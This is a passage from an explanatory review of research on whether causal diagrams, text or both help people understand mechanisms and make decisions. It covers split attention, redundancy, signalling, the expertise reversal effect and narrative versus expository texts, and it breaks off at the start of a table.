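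Evidence from diagnosis is also favourable. Müller, de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues (2013) asked expert clinicians and novices which symptoms would be most informative for diagnosing a mental disorder. Both groups made better choices when they had a causal diagram, because they picked symptoms from different causal chains. Two symptoms from the same chain tend to occur together, so the second adds little information. In the garage, the warning light already shows whether there is a leak, so a second gauge for the fluid level would be less useful than inspecting the seal.

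Results are less consistent when people have to control a system. In the experiments Müller reviews, participants changed the inputs of a simulated system, such as a chemical plant, and watched the outputs. Diagrams showing which inputs raised or lowered which outputs helped under particular conditions in some studies and made no difference in others.

### Decisions about weight, diabetes and savings

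The least favourable results come from everyday decisions. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people to advise Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight. Jane could walk for 30 minutes every weekend, keep a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less TV. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause. Some people saw only the question, while others also saw standard guidance on body weight, as text or as a causal graph.

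Most people already knew the answer, and both kinds of guidance made them less likely to choose it. The difference between text and diagram was small enough to be chance. A second experiment used a question about managing type 2 diabetes, and the diagram greatly improved the answers of people who did not have the disease. Both results held up when the researchers repeated the questions with new participants:

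| Percentage correct | No information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Weight, repeated | 89.1 | 81.3 | 77.4 |
| Diabetes, people without it | 69.9 | not tested | 86.6 |
| Diabetes, repeated | 66.9 | not tested | 86.6 |

Confidence changed in the same direction as accuracy. With a diagram, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% for the weight question and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% for the diabetes question.

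Zheng and colleagues suggest that causal information helps people who are new to a subject and hinders those with experience of it. Their second experiment allows a comparison of people with and without diabetes on the same question, but it included only 23 people with type 2 diabetes. Eight of the 13 who saw no diagram answered correctly, compared with five of the ten who saw one, so one more correct answer in the second group would have nearly closed the gap. A later experiment, which used a different diabetes question, included only 19 people with the disease. All of those given no causal information answered correctly, compared with 41.7% of those given it. These samples are far too small to establish that experience reverses the benefit.

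In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) investigated why causal information can make decisions worse. They gave 337 people four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes, and asked them to explain their reasoning. People chose the right answer 61.6% of the time with no information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. The difference between text and diagram could easily be due to chance. The researchers had picked two of the four questions because causal information had already made people do worse on them, so these averages probably overstate how much causal information harms decisions in general.

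The explanations show that, besides reading the graph, people considered how hard each option would be, its possible side effects and what they would like to do themselves. One participant thought a healthy diet was the hardest option because it takes effort every day, while another thought it was one of the easier ones. People given text were less likely to answer correctly if their beliefs partly matched the information, and people given a diagram were more likely to answer correctly if they said they had relied only on the information. This suggests that combining a graph with one's own knowledge is difficult, but these are only correlations, and the study did not measure what people knew beforehand.

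### Simple graphs and highlighted paths

The guidance in these experiments covered more than the decision people had to make. Kleinberg and Marsh's *It's Complicated* tested whether this mattered by giving people a large graph of the causes of body weight, a small graph with only the part of the large one relevant to each question, or no graph. People with the small graphs answered 84.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.1% for people with the large graph and 68.3% for people with none. The small graphs also worked better for made-up questions about dancing aliens, with 81.4% correct against 62.6%, so excess detail is a problem even for readers who have no prior beliefs.

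In a second experiment, Kleinberg and Marsh kept the large graph but coloured the relevant path orange. People answered 75.7% of the weight questions correctly with highlighting and 61.5% without it. People with no graph got 65.4%, so it is less certain that a highlighted graph is better than no graph. On the alien questions, highlighting made no statistically significant difference. Müller describes later work by the same researchers in which adding just one or two nodes to a simple graph made it less useful.

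A small graph can also change people's answers. One question was about Daniel, who wants to lose weight and spends his weekends watching TV and cooking. The graph showed a chain from food advertisements through diet to body weight. People could advise Daniel to add vegetables to his recipes, which would directly change his diet, or to fast-forward through the commercials.

| | Add vegetables | Skip commercials |
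|---|---|---|
| No graph | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Large graph | 84.6% | 12.1% |
| Small graph | 44.3% | 54.5% |

The small graph turned an option that almost nobody had considered into the most popular one, probably because it put the advertisements at the start of the chain. But an intervention is more likely to fail if its effect has to pass through more uncertain links. In a question by Zheng and colleagues, telepathic aliens form a chain, and each passes a thought to the next with a probability of 90%. Putting the thought into the mind of the alien just before the target works 90% of the time, while starting one alien earlier works only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With a diagram, 23.4% of people made the mistake of starting earlier, compared with 16.6% with text.

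### Symptoms and root causes

Treating an early cause is the better choice when the aim is to stop a problem from coming back. Müller tested whether knowing the mechanism leads people to do this. 47 people with no experience of trimming horses' hooves rated and chose treatments for five hoof problems. In one problem, an overgrown hoof wall tears the tissue next to it, and an infection sets in. Disinfecting the hoof removes only the symptom, shortening the wall removes the cause, and another treatment acts on an even earlier cause in a different part of the hoof.

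Each person received a different amount of information for each problem. For one problem they saw only the names of the treatments, and for another they saw every step by which each treatment worked, in a larger graph that also showed other influences.

| Information | Chose to treat the symptom | Chose the earliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Name of treatment only | 25 of 47 | 2 of 47 |
| Whether it helps or harms | 18 | 1 |
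| Main step of the mechanism | 22 | 5 |
| Every step | 22 | 9 |
| Every step, within a larger graph | 22 | 11 |

Most of the remaining choices went to treatments that acted on a cause closer to the problem. Simply learning whether a treatment helped or harmed had the largest effect on people's ratings. It lowered the average rating of treatments that made the problem worse from −1.6 to −4.6, on a scale from −5 to 5. Seeing the full mechanism made people more willing to act on the earliest cause, but nearly half still preferred to treat the symptom.

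Some participants told Müller they had looked mainly at whether the line ended in an arrow or a block, or had preferred the treatment with only one step. They were reading the notation without thinking much about what happens in a hoof. Others may have had a sensible reason for their choice, since someone has to disinfect an infected hoof whatever else they do. Participants rated how suitable each treatment was for solving the problem, and the scale did not mention whether the problem would return. The study had no text condition, so it can't show whether prose would have helped people think about the mechanism more carefully.

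### Is the format to blame?

Information about weight and savings did about as much harm when presented as text as it did in a diagram, which suggests that the arrows weren't what misled people. Results for invented problems also support this. When Zheng and colleagues asked about music-making robots, the telepathic aliens and the speed of a conveyor belt, people answered 81.0% of the questions correctly with diagrams and 79.2% with text.

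Although the averages were similar, the results differed between questions. On the robot question, in which several colours of light affected two robots, people did better with a diagram (81.1%) than with text (69.4%). On the alien question, which involved a single chain, they did better with text (78.6%) than with a diagram (70.2%). This fits the earlier evidence that arrows help little with a short chain and become more useful when causes branch.

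Prior beliefs probably explain some of the trouble with familiar topics. In the same experiment, people did worse on the real-world questions, answering 65.2% correctly with diagrams and 57.5% with text, but those questions may have been harder. Experience alone doesn't explain the results, because causal information lowered accuracy on a question about retirement savings from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not people had managed a retirement plan. Zheng and colleagues consider the expertise reversal effect, in which help for novices hinders people who know the subject, but doubt it is the main cause, since people's actual knowledge did not predict how well they used the information.

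The highlighting experiment points to a different problem, which is finding the part of the graph that matters. The coloured and plain graphs contained the same information, and both groups of readers presumably had similar beliefs about weight. Since colouring the path improved their answers, much of the difficulty must have been in finding it. In practice, though, someone has to know which part matters before they can highlight it. Müller objects that many of these tasks only required people to find the box that matched the right answer, when the other options were as implausible as eating takeaway pizza to lose weight. People can do that without understanding the mechanism, and extra boxes make it harder.

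The answer keys are another weakness. When Zheng and colleagues asked about Jane, the share of people who told her to avoid her friends rose from 0.9% without the diagram to 4.4% with it. The graph included social life as an indirect cause of weight gain, so these people may have used it correctly and still been marked wrong. This increase accounts for 3.5 of the 8.7 percentage points by which accuracy fell. The large sample makes the result for this question precise, but it is only one question, and different answer options might have changed the result.

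These experiments give little reason to avoid causal graphs, but they give reason to doubt that a general-purpose graph will improve people's decisions. A graph seems most likely to help when its readers are new to the subject and it shows only what they need for the decision. Text with the same unneeded information as a general-purpose graph would probably help them no more than the graph.

### What would have happened otherwise

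Mason, Zheng, Kleinberg and Müller did not ask people what would have happened if things had been different. They mostly asked which action to take next or which variables affect which. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment on reasoning about past events. In it, people who drew causal models of the evidence in a legal case preferred simpler explanations than people who only described the evidence, and gave different reasons for their judgements. But explaining what happened is different from working out what would have happened without one of the causes.

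People who use a causal graph to answer intervention questions well may still struggle with counterfactual ones, because the graph describes how things work in general and a counterfactual also depends on the facts of one case. Müller suspects that the lack of such facts affected even the choice of treatments. The diagrams showed that an overgrown hoof wall can cause an infection, but nothing confirmed that this horse's wall was overgrown. An author can add these facts by shading the boxes for events that occurred or by writing a sentence under the graph.

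The brake example would make a simple test. Readers would see either the graph or an equivalent text. They would then learn how common each fault is and that one car's pedal sank, and estimate the chance that the pedal would still have sunk without a leak. Someone who answers 10% has given the chance for a random car, ignoring the evidence that this car's pedal sank. If readers then learn that the seal was sound, they should conclude that the pedal would have stayed firm without a leak.

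## How should a diagram and a text of one mechanism be combined?

A sentence under a causal graph can supply facts that the arrows leave out, but it also gives the reader more to do. Someone who reads "the fluid pushes two small pistons outward" beneath a cutaway of the brake has to remember the phrase, find the pistons in the drawing, and find their place in the text again. This matching takes up working memory that the reader needs to understand the brake. If either the text or the drawing would have been enough alone, the reader may be worse off with both.

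Psychologists call this problem split attention. Distance seems to make it worse, at least in simple tasks. In *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* (Pouw, Rop and colleagues, 2019), people judged how similar two cards were while doing a memory task. When the cards were further apart, people took longer and did worse on the memory task. *Effects of spatial distance on the effectiveness of mental and physical integration* (De Koning, Rop and Paas, 2020) describes an experiment by Bauhoff, Huff and Schwan in which people compared two pictures of a pendulum clock. People looked back and forth less often when the pictures were further apart, which suggests that they were relying more on memory.

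### Three reasons to use both

A second representation has to help readers enough to justify this effort. Ainsworth (2014), in *The multiple representations principle in multimedia learning*, describes three ways it can help, using a framework she proposed in 1999 and refined in 2006.

A diagram and a text can complement each other, because each contains something the other lacks or makes different conclusions easy to draw. For example, a cutaway of a brake can show where the pistons are, while the accompanying paragraph mentions friction. Readers can use whichever suits their question, so they don't always have to connect the two.

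A familiar representation can also constrain how people read an unfamiliar one. In Ainsworth's example, a computer simulation shows a moving car alongside graphs of its motion. A student might think a flat line on the velocity graph means the car has stopped, but the animation shows it still moving. Similarly, a diagram with arrows from two switches to a lamp fits ten different devices, and the sentence "the lamp lights if either switch is on, or both" leaves only one. This works only if the reader sees how the two representations correspond. The familiar one can also mislead, since students who see a car may expect friction, which the simulation leaves out.

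Finally, people can understand a mechanism more deeply by relating two representations of it. A reader who compares the cutaway of the brake with the row of boxes can work out which features of the drawing matter. The shoes must lie between the pistons and the drum for the pistons to press them against it, but nothing in the row of boxes depends on the colour of the shoes or the length of the tube. Ainsworth finds little evidence that novices benefit in this way, because they often struggle to relate the representations.

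### Text inside the diagram or apart from it

Putting each piece of text next to the part it describes, which psychologists call spatial contiguity, can reduce searching. In a typical experiment, one group studies a picture with the text below it, and another studies the same picture with each sentence beside the part it describes. Cenkci and Schroeder (2018), in *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, pooled 58 comparisons with 2,426 participants and found an average benefit of g = 0.63 for the integrated version. If scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of that version would outscore about 74% of those who read the separated one.

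*Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier meta-analysis by Ginns, which found a larger benefit for material with many interacting parts (d = 0.78) than for simple material (d = 0.28). This fits the working-memory explanation, because a reader who is keeping track of several parts has less capacity left for searching.

Several recent experiments, however, have found no benefit from putting the text inside the picture. Zhang, de Koning and Paas (*Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, 2024) gave 146 university students 12 minutes to study the nephron, the working unit of the kidney, with the text either inside the picture or apart from it, on a large or small display. Across both sizes, students averaged about 10.0 out of 24 on comprehension with the integrated version and 9.8 with the separated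 one. The difference is about 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of roughly a third of a standard deviation either way, so a benefit as large as 0.63 standard deviations is very unlikely for this lesson. Zhang and colleagues list other failures to find the effect, including Cammeraat, Rop and de Koning (2020).

One possible reason is that the nephron materials already had a labelled picture and text split into short segments. Zhang and colleagues note that Florax and Ploetzner found labels and short segments helpful when text and picture are apart. The medium may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues had found a benefit with the same materials on large sheets of paper, and the effects in the 2018 meta-analysis were larger on paper than on screens.

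The working-memory explanation also has weaker support than the benefit itself. *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2020) reviewed experiments that measured mental effort. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of these experiments did not confirm that separated text causes more unnecessary effort. The measures may be too crude to detect it, since researchers often ask people to rate how hard or unclear the material was.

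### Text that repeats the diagram

If a diagram has an arrow from "fluid leak" to "pedal sinks", the caption "A fluid leak makes the pedal sink" adds no information, but the reader has to match it with the arrow to find that out. Cognitive load theory, which attributes many learning difficulties to the limits of working memory, predicts that such redundancy harms learning.

The evidence on redundancy is harder to interpret than the prediction, partly because researchers use the word inconsistently, as Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2023) point out in *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*. Some mean that two sources have the same content, while others mean that too much material arrives through one channel, such as the eyes. The best-known figures also have little bearing on a printed paragraph beside a printed graph, because they concern words that people hear and read at the same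 time. In a meta-analysis of 57 studies that Noetel and colleagues summarise, this repetition helped slightly (g = 0.15), mainly when compared with only hearing the words.

The space-travel experiment comes closer to showing that repetition does harm, since pupils recalled more steps from the causal diagram alone than from the diagram with the text. But the text also contained many other facts, so repetition may not be the cause. Repetition may even help in some cases, perhaps including the captions in Mayer's pump illustrations. The case against repetition therefore rests more on saving the reader's time than on proof of harm.

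### Colours, labels and other signals

Writers can also mark which words go with which parts of the diagram, for example by printing the word "piston" in the same blue as the piston in the drawing. Researchers call this signalling, a term that also covers arrows, bold type and phrases such as "the main cause is". The largest meta-analysis in Noetel and colleagues' overview, with 103 studies and 12,201 participants, found that signals improved retention (effect size 0.33) and transfer (0.53). Another, limited to 29 randomised studies, put the overall effect at 0.38. Signals in the text generally helped more than signals in the graphics.

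These averages combine many kinds of signal, so they don't isolate the benefit of matching colours. For causal graphs, the most direct evidence comes from Kleinberg and Marsh. Their highlighted path helped with questions about body weight but not reliably with questions about aliens.

Most of this research changes one feature of a lesson at a time, but *When more isn't better* reports a test of many design principles at once. Each of 65 people watched three ten-minute videos on different topics in perception, one with carefully designed text and graphics, one with plain bullet points and one with only a title slide. Their average scores on those topics were 7.00, 6.78 and 6.63 out of 10, in that order, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They found the carefully designed video more engaging, so a writer can't judge how well a layout teaches by how much readers like it.

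### Having readers make the links

Even when a page integrates words and a drawing well, readers may not think about how the two correspond. In *Encouraging the Active Integration of Information During Learning*, Bodemer and Ploetzner had 84 social science students study statistical graphics for ten minutes in one of three ways. Some saw the explanations apart from the graphics, with matching numbers to connect them. Others saw the explanations already in place. The rest had to drag each explanation to the right part of the graphic and could then check their answers. All the students then explored interactive versions of the graphics for 45 minutes before taking a 32-question test.

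Students who had dragged the explanations into place did best. The three ways of studying accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores, a large effect. But only those students could check whether they had matched the words and graphics correctly, so some of their advantage may have come from the feedback.

A follow-up found a smaller benefit. In *Enhancing Simulation-Based Learning through Active External Integration of Representations*, Bodemer (2004) taught 48 students about motion using graphs. Some students received labelled graphs, and others had to add the labels themselves. On questions that required putting a graph into words, students who added the labels got 37% right, compared with 21% for the others. After both groups had explored a simulation, the figures were 52% and 40%. On two other types of question, the labelling group's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

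When a diagram and its text are separate, working out where each piece of text belongs probably matters more than moving it there. De Koning and colleagues gave 92 psychology students a diagram of a light-switching circuit with the text below it. Some students dragged each piece of text to its place in the diagram, and others only imagined doing so. Those who imagined it recalled more, by about half a standard deviation, but the groups did not differ in comprehension or transfer. Everyone who dragged the text put it in the right place, so misplaced text can't explain their lower recall.

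### A picture of the wrong shape

A picture can also interfere with understanding even when readers successfully connect it to the text. Schnotz and Bannert (2003), in *Construction and interference in learning from multiple representation*, taught 60 university students why times and dates differ around the world. Everyone read the same 2,750-word text, apart from small wording changes to refer to the pictures. One group also saw "carpet" diagrams, which show the Earth as a flat strip moving along a line of times and dates. Another saw circle diagrams, which show the Earth from above the North Pole, turning inside a ring of times and dates.

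The students then answered two kinds of question from memory. Some were about time differences, such as what day and time it is in Los Angeles when it is 2 p.m. on Tuesday in Tokyo. Others were about travelling around the world, such as why Magellan's sailors believed they had arrived on a Wednesday when it was already Thursday. Each diagram contained enough information to answer both kinds.

| Material studied | Time differences, correct out of 16 | Travel around the world, correct out of 16 |
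|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10.30 | 10.15 |
| Text and carpet diagrams | 9.05 | 8.50 |
| Text and circle diagrams | 7.20 | 10.85 |

Students with circle diagrams scored about 1.1 standard deviations lower on time differences than students with only the text (p = 0.009). Students with carpet diagrams seemed to do worse on questions about travel, but that difference could be due to chance. Neither diagram reliably improved on the text alone. Schnotz and Bannert conclude that readers carry a picture's structure over into their mental model. A rotating circle suits a journey that ends where it began, but hours are easier to count forwards or backwards along a line.

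The same could happen with a mechanism that contains feedback, such as the one that limits acetyl-CoA in the cell. If the diagram is a straight row of boxes and only the text mentions the feedback, readers may remember a one-way process and might then predict that surplus acetyl-CoA will keep growing.

### Writing an account to go with a graph

The garage's graph of the sinking pedal can serve as an example. Each number below connects an arrow to a note:

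```
warning light on <--1-- fluid leak --2--> pedal sinks <--3-- worn seal
```

Arrow 1 shows that the warning light comes on whenever there is a fluid leak, and at no other time. Arrows 2 and 3 show that a fluid leak or a worn seal is enough by itself to make the pedal sink, and that nothing else does. No arrow joins the fluid leak and the worn seal because neither makes the other more likely.

The notes use the same names as the boxes. If the text called the leak "loss of hydraulic pressure", readers would have to work out that the two are the same. None of the experiments above compared matching names with different ones, so this rule is an extrapolation from research on signalling and the general account of searching.

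The arrows in the graph show what affects what, and the notes explain how the two faults combine and what the missing arrow means. Arrows express these last two things badly, which is a reason to put them in words, but there is little direct evidence for dividing the content this way. If people will also read the notes without the graph, the writer has to repeat the causal links in words.

Placing text next to the part it describes has the most evidence, though most of that evidence comes from pictures. De Koning and colleagues report that earlier studies with their light-switching circuit also found better learning when the text was inside the diagram. A circuit diagram resembles a node-link diagram because it consists of symbols joined by lines, but its lines represent wires, not causes. Studies that found benefits from having readers connect the text to the diagram themselves used statistical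 graphics, motion graphs and that same circuit, so the benefits may not be as large for a causal graph.

A graph with fifty boxes has no room for a sentence beside every arrow. The writer could instead put a small graph next to each paragraph, showing only the part the paragraph explains. Kleinberg and Marsh's results with small graphs support this, although their readers had no text to match to the graphs.

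## Does the better format depend on what the reader already knows?

The notes beside the garage's graph of the sinking pedal would help someone who knows nothing about brakes. An experienced mechanic already knows that a worn seal is enough to make the pedal sink, and may find the notes a nuisance. Help that benefits novices can stop helping people who know the subject, or even make them do worse, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

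### Why help might become a hindrance

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) attributes the effect to the limits of working memory. Novices have no stored knowledge to guide their attention, so they try one thing after another, which quickly uses up their capacity. An explanation can stand in for the knowledge they lack. Experts given the same explanation have to match each statement with what they already know, which also uses capacity, especially if the text describes the mechanism differently from how they think about it. Readers in between can rely on their own knowledge for the familiar parts and on the explanation for the rest.

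Motivation may also play a part. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a blog post for teachers, suggests that extra support makes novices feel more competent but can make experts feel less in control. Experts need less text if the problem is working memory, but letting them choose might be enough if the problem is motivation.

### Apprentices before and after training

Most studies of the effect compare novices with people who know more, but who may also differ from them in age or ability. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller instead trained people over several weeks and tested them along the way. In a 1998 study, trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams that had either explanations printed inside them or no text.

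In a second study, *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction*, Kalyuga et al. (2000) used a chart that shows machinists how fast to run a drill or a lathe. They first divided inexperienced trade apprentices among four formats, including the chart with a spoken explanation and the chart alone. In the spoken version, described in *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000), apprentices clicked on a step and heard, for example, how to find the range of cutting speeds for bronze, while the screen highlighted the matching part of the chart.

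The effect sizes below compare a diagram with an explanation to the diagram alone. Positive numbers mean that the explanation helped.

| Material and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams, operation and troubleshooting | 1.67 (17 people) | −0.44 (30 people) |
| Wiring diagrams, fault-finding | 1.89 (17 people) | −0.88 (30 people) |
| Cutting-speed chart | 1.18 (30 people) | −0.62 (38 people) |

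If scores followed a bell curve, the average untrained person given a wiring diagram with text would have outscored about 95% of those given one without text on the first test. After training, the average person without text would have outscored about 67% of those with it. Trainees' ratings of the material's difficulty reversed in the same way.

In these studies, the explanations almost certainly stopped helping, but it is less certain that they did harm. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% intervals after training run from about −1.2 to 0.3, −1.6 to −0.1 and −1.3 to 0.0. Only the second, for fault-finding, clearly excludes zero.

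The harm may also depend on whether readers can skip the explanation. Partway through the training on the cutting-speed chart, the two formats did not differ significantly. The chart alone did better only after more training and a change in procedure, in which the spoken explanation started immediately and ran without a break, and everyone had exactly 45 seconds with the material. Readers could have ignored a printed paragraph, though text inside a diagram is harder to ignore than text below it.

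"Expert" also has a narrow meaning in this research. Kalyuga uses it for anyone who can perform one kind of task fluently, and notes that even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. In this sense, someone could become an expert at using a chart after a few weeks of practice without being a master machinist.

### How far the effect extends

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect in 2025. According to Learning and the Brain, it pools 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants and confirms that learners with little prior knowledge learn more when they get more support. But "support" covers much more than adding text to a diagram. Some studies in Kalyuga's earlier review compare worked solutions with unaided problem-solving, and others compare ways to navigate linked pages. A writer can't determine how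 much text a diagram needs from an average over such varied teaching methods.

Some of the studies in Kalyuga's review are closer to that question. In 1992, Lambiotte and Dansereau gave students a lecture with a knowledge map (a kind of concept map), an outline or a plain list of terms. Compared with the list, the map improved recall of central ideas among students who knew little about the subject (0.61) and worsened it among those who knew more (−0.85). The outline worsened the more knowledgeable students' recall even further (−1.05), so the map's boxes and links were probably not the cause. Perhaps both aids organised the material in a way that conflicted with how these students already organised it. With only 37 students at each level of knowledge, the figures are imprecise.

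Whether a reader counts as an expert also depends on how hard the material is. In 2006, Lee and colleagues taught middle-school pupils about gases with a simulation that showed temperature, pressure and volume as words and numbers. One version added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When the lesson dealt with two of the three quantities at a time, the pictures greatly helped pupils who knew little science (1.60) and greatly hindered those who knew more (−1.39). When all three could change, the pictures helped both groups.

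### Diagrams take learning too

The trained apprentices did well with a bare diagram, but bare diagrams aren't necessarily easy to read. In *Why looking isn’t always seeing* (1995), an article about graphical programming, Marian Petre concludes that the difference between text and pictures matters less than how well a representation supports the conventions experts expect. Someone drawing a circuit might, for example, cluster the parts that work together. An experienced reader would take the cluster as a hint, while a novice might overlook it or find meaning in an accidental gap, like the person who wondered about the white space in a network diagram.

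Readers have to learn even the picture conventions that seem obvious. The paper *Correction* describes the experience of Bishop, who worked with children in a non-Western culture in the 1970s. The children had trouble with perspective, the left-to-right order of comic strip panels, and drawings that imply motion by showing an object in mid-movement, so they learned much less from pictures than one might expect. Drawings of mechanisms often use all three conventions.

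Knowing the subject also helps people read a diagram. *Are Pictures Always Worth a Thousand Words?* (Renner, 2010) summarises studies in which Hegarty and Just found that knowledgeable readers could pick out the relevant parts of a diagram and understand the system even when the text left things out. Readers who knew less needed the text to direct them to the parts that mattered.

Potelle and Rouet (2003) found a similar pattern in a study that Kalyuga reviews. People with little knowledge remembered more of the content of a set of linked pages when they had a hierarchical map than when they had a network map, which links topics without a strict hierarchy (0.84). They remembered more even with an alphabetical list than with the network map (0.60). For people who knew more, the network map was better than either (by 0.73 and 0.53). Each comparison included only 15 to 18 people at each level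 of knowledge, but the result suggests that a web of links with no obvious place to start is a poor choice for beginners.

People also differ in spatial ability, the ability to form and transform mental images, for example by rotating them. Renner reports that Mayer and Sims found in 1994 that diagrams helped students with low spatial ability less. They speculated that these students put so much effort into forming the image that they have little left for connecting it with the words. Other research has not settled how spatial ability affects the way people combine text and pictures. Spatial ability may matter less for a causal graph, because following an arrow doesn't require imagining a part turning.

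### Tightly and loosely connected prose

Texts also differ in how much they help readers. A mechanic who reads "The seal was worn. The pedal sank." can supply the missing steps, but a novice may not even realise that one event caused the other. "Because the seal was worn, it let fluid leak past the piston, and so the pedal sank" states the connections between the facts, so researchers call it more cohesive.

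In 1996, McNamara and colleagues gave people a science text with or without added explanations that made it more cohesive. On questions that required problem-solving or inference, readers who knew little about the subject did better with the explanations, and knowledgeable readers did better without them. On questions that tested memory of the text, everyone did better with them. An author whose readers only need to remember the facts therefore has little reason to leave the explanations out.

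McNamara and colleagues thought the gaps made knowledgeable readers think more actively. Kalyuga suggests the added explanations were redundant for them. If gaps make readers work harder, they should rate a text with gaps as more demanding. In similar experiments, knowledgeable readers rated the version with fewer explanations as less demanding, which favours Kalyuga's account, though those experiments tested different readers.

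For a master's thesis, Renner tested cohesion and diagrams together. Renner gave 179 undergraduates a difficult text about cell division, either the 650-word original or a more cohesive 901-word version. The text was on the left half of the page for some students and on the right for others, and the other half was either blank or had labelled drawings of the stages. The students then answered 14 questions from memory. Half the questions could be answered from a single sentence in the text, and the other half required combining several sentences.

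Drawings raised the average score from 26% to 35%, and cohesion raised it from 26% to 34%. Renner then split the students at the median of their knowledge of biology:

- **Students who knew less** benefited from cohesion when they had no drawings. They answered 36% of the single-sentence questions correctly with the cohesive text and 18% with the original. With drawings, the figures were 30% and 26%. The drawings had no reliable overall benefit for them.
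- **Students who knew more** did better with drawings on the questions that required combining sentences, by about half a standard deviation. Cohesion helped them on the single-sentence questions, but only when they also had the drawings.

This is almost the opposite of an expertise reversal, since the more knowledgeable students gained more from having both kinds of help. But they were just the upper half of a group that found the material very hard, and they averaged 40%. They were probably more like Kalyuga's intermediate readers, who know enough to use an explanation but still need one.

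Reading skill also mattered. Less skilled readers of the original text scored about 25% with drawings and 16% without. A more cohesive text helped them by a similar amount when they had no drawings, but combining it with drawings added little further benefit. For less skilled readers, a drawing may make up for connections that the text leaves out.

The position of the text had a less certain effect. Students did better on the single-sentence questions when the text was on the right (46% against 39%). Renner suggests that people who read from left to right pay more attention to a drawing on the left. However, among students who had drawings, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Renner also made many comparisons between small groups, and some would look convincing by chance alone.

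### Knowing the subject and knowing the notation

Knowing a subject is different from knowing how to read its diagrams, but most of these experiments did not separate the two. An experienced mechanic, for example, may never have seen a causal graph. The machinists' apprentices practised with the cutting-speed chart, so by the end they may have needed no explanation because they understood drilling better, because they had learned to read the chart, or both. Petre's view that diagrams take experience to read does not conflict with the finding that trained people do best with the diagram alone, because the apprentices had that experience.

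| | Unfamiliar with the notation | Familiar with the notation |
|---|---|---|
| **New to the subject** | Diagram with text joined to it | Diagram or text (indirect evidence only) |
| **Knows the subject** | No direct evidence; perhaps short text, or a diagram with a key to its symbols | Diagram alone after thorough training; diagram with cohesive text for people with some knowledge |

The evidence on readers who know the notation but not the subject is indirect. It comes from experiments with invented problems, such as ones about telepathic aliens, where participants had no prior knowledge of the subject but most could presumably follow a few arrows. These readers did about equally well with diagrams and text in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, and they traced links between letters better with a diagram in Mason's studies. Neither team measured beforehand how well participants could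 read the notation.

The closest evidence on people who know the subject but not the notation is the study in which expert clinicians chose better symptoms to check when they had a causal diagram. But it compared the diagram with no diagram, not with text, and some of the clinicians may have used such diagrams before. The experiments on decisions about diabetes included too few people with the disease to answer this question.

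Researchers could fill both gaps by teaching knowledge of brakes and skill at reading causal graphs separately. Half the participants would learn how brakes work by handling a real one. Half of those participants, and half of the rest, would practise reading causal graphs about unrelated topics. Everyone would then get a graph, a text or both explaining a new kind of brake, and try to find a fault in the brake.

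Authors often have to write for novices and experts at once. Kalyuga recommends spoken explanations that experienced learners can easily turn off, and the same should work for on-screen notes. Showing the notes at first and letting experts close them would be safer than hiding them until someone clicks, because a novice may not know which notes to open.

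## Is a story easier to understand than plain exposition?

Phrases such as "because the seal was worn" help novices, who may not work out the connection on their own. Readers of a story can often supply the connection themselves. For example, they know that a character will feel hurt if her friends hold a party and don't invite her. Mar, Li and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* to explain why stories might be easier to understand than essays. People experience their own lives as a series of events with causes, organised around goals, and they hear stories years before they read their first essay. Essays tend to cover unfamiliar ideas in unfamiliar words, and they often lack words such as "because" to connect those ideas.

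### How readers connect the events

In the 1980s, the psychologists Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek helped develop an account of story understanding as problem solving, in which readers find the causal links that lead from a story's opening to its outcome.

Van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000), in *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing*, describe two tests for a causal link between events. One event is necessary for another if, in the circumstances of the story, the second would not have happened without the first. It is sufficient if the second is likely to follow. Suppose Jimmy opens a door, walks through the doorway and slams the door behind him. Opening the door was necessary for walking through. Walking through was necessary for slamming the door behind him, but not sufficient, because he could have done many other things next. If he had adjusted his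 collar instead of slamming the door, that event would have followed the others without being causally linked to them.

Together, the links form a causal network. Fletcher, Arthur and Skeate describe a simple story in which 23 causal or enabling relations connect 17 states and events. A chain of 17 states and events would need only 16 links, so even a simple story can have a more complicated structure than a chain.

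Several kinds of evidence suggest that readers use the causal links in a story. People recall a statement more often, and retrieve it from memory faster, if it has many causal connections to the rest of the story. Writers also rely on causes. Van den Broek and colleagues asked 30 students to continue a story at 16 points. Of the 480 continuations, 414 had a causal link to the sentence before, and 409 of those described a consequence of it. The prompt, "What happened next?", encouraged students to move forward in time but did not require a causal link.

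This account explains why causal links make a text memorable, whether or not it has characters. The expository paragraph about the drum brake and the story about Ana and the deer have the same links from the pedal to the wheel. The story mainly adds Ana's reason for braking. A story should therefore have a smaller advantage over exposition that follows a mechanism step by step than over an essay that jumps between topics.

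### Stories against essays

Mar and colleagues pooled 150 effects from 37 articles, with 33,078 participants. On average, people did better with stories than with essays (g = 0.55). If scores followed a bell curve, the average story reader would outscore about 71% of essay readers.

| Comparisons | Number of effects | Average advantage of stories (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
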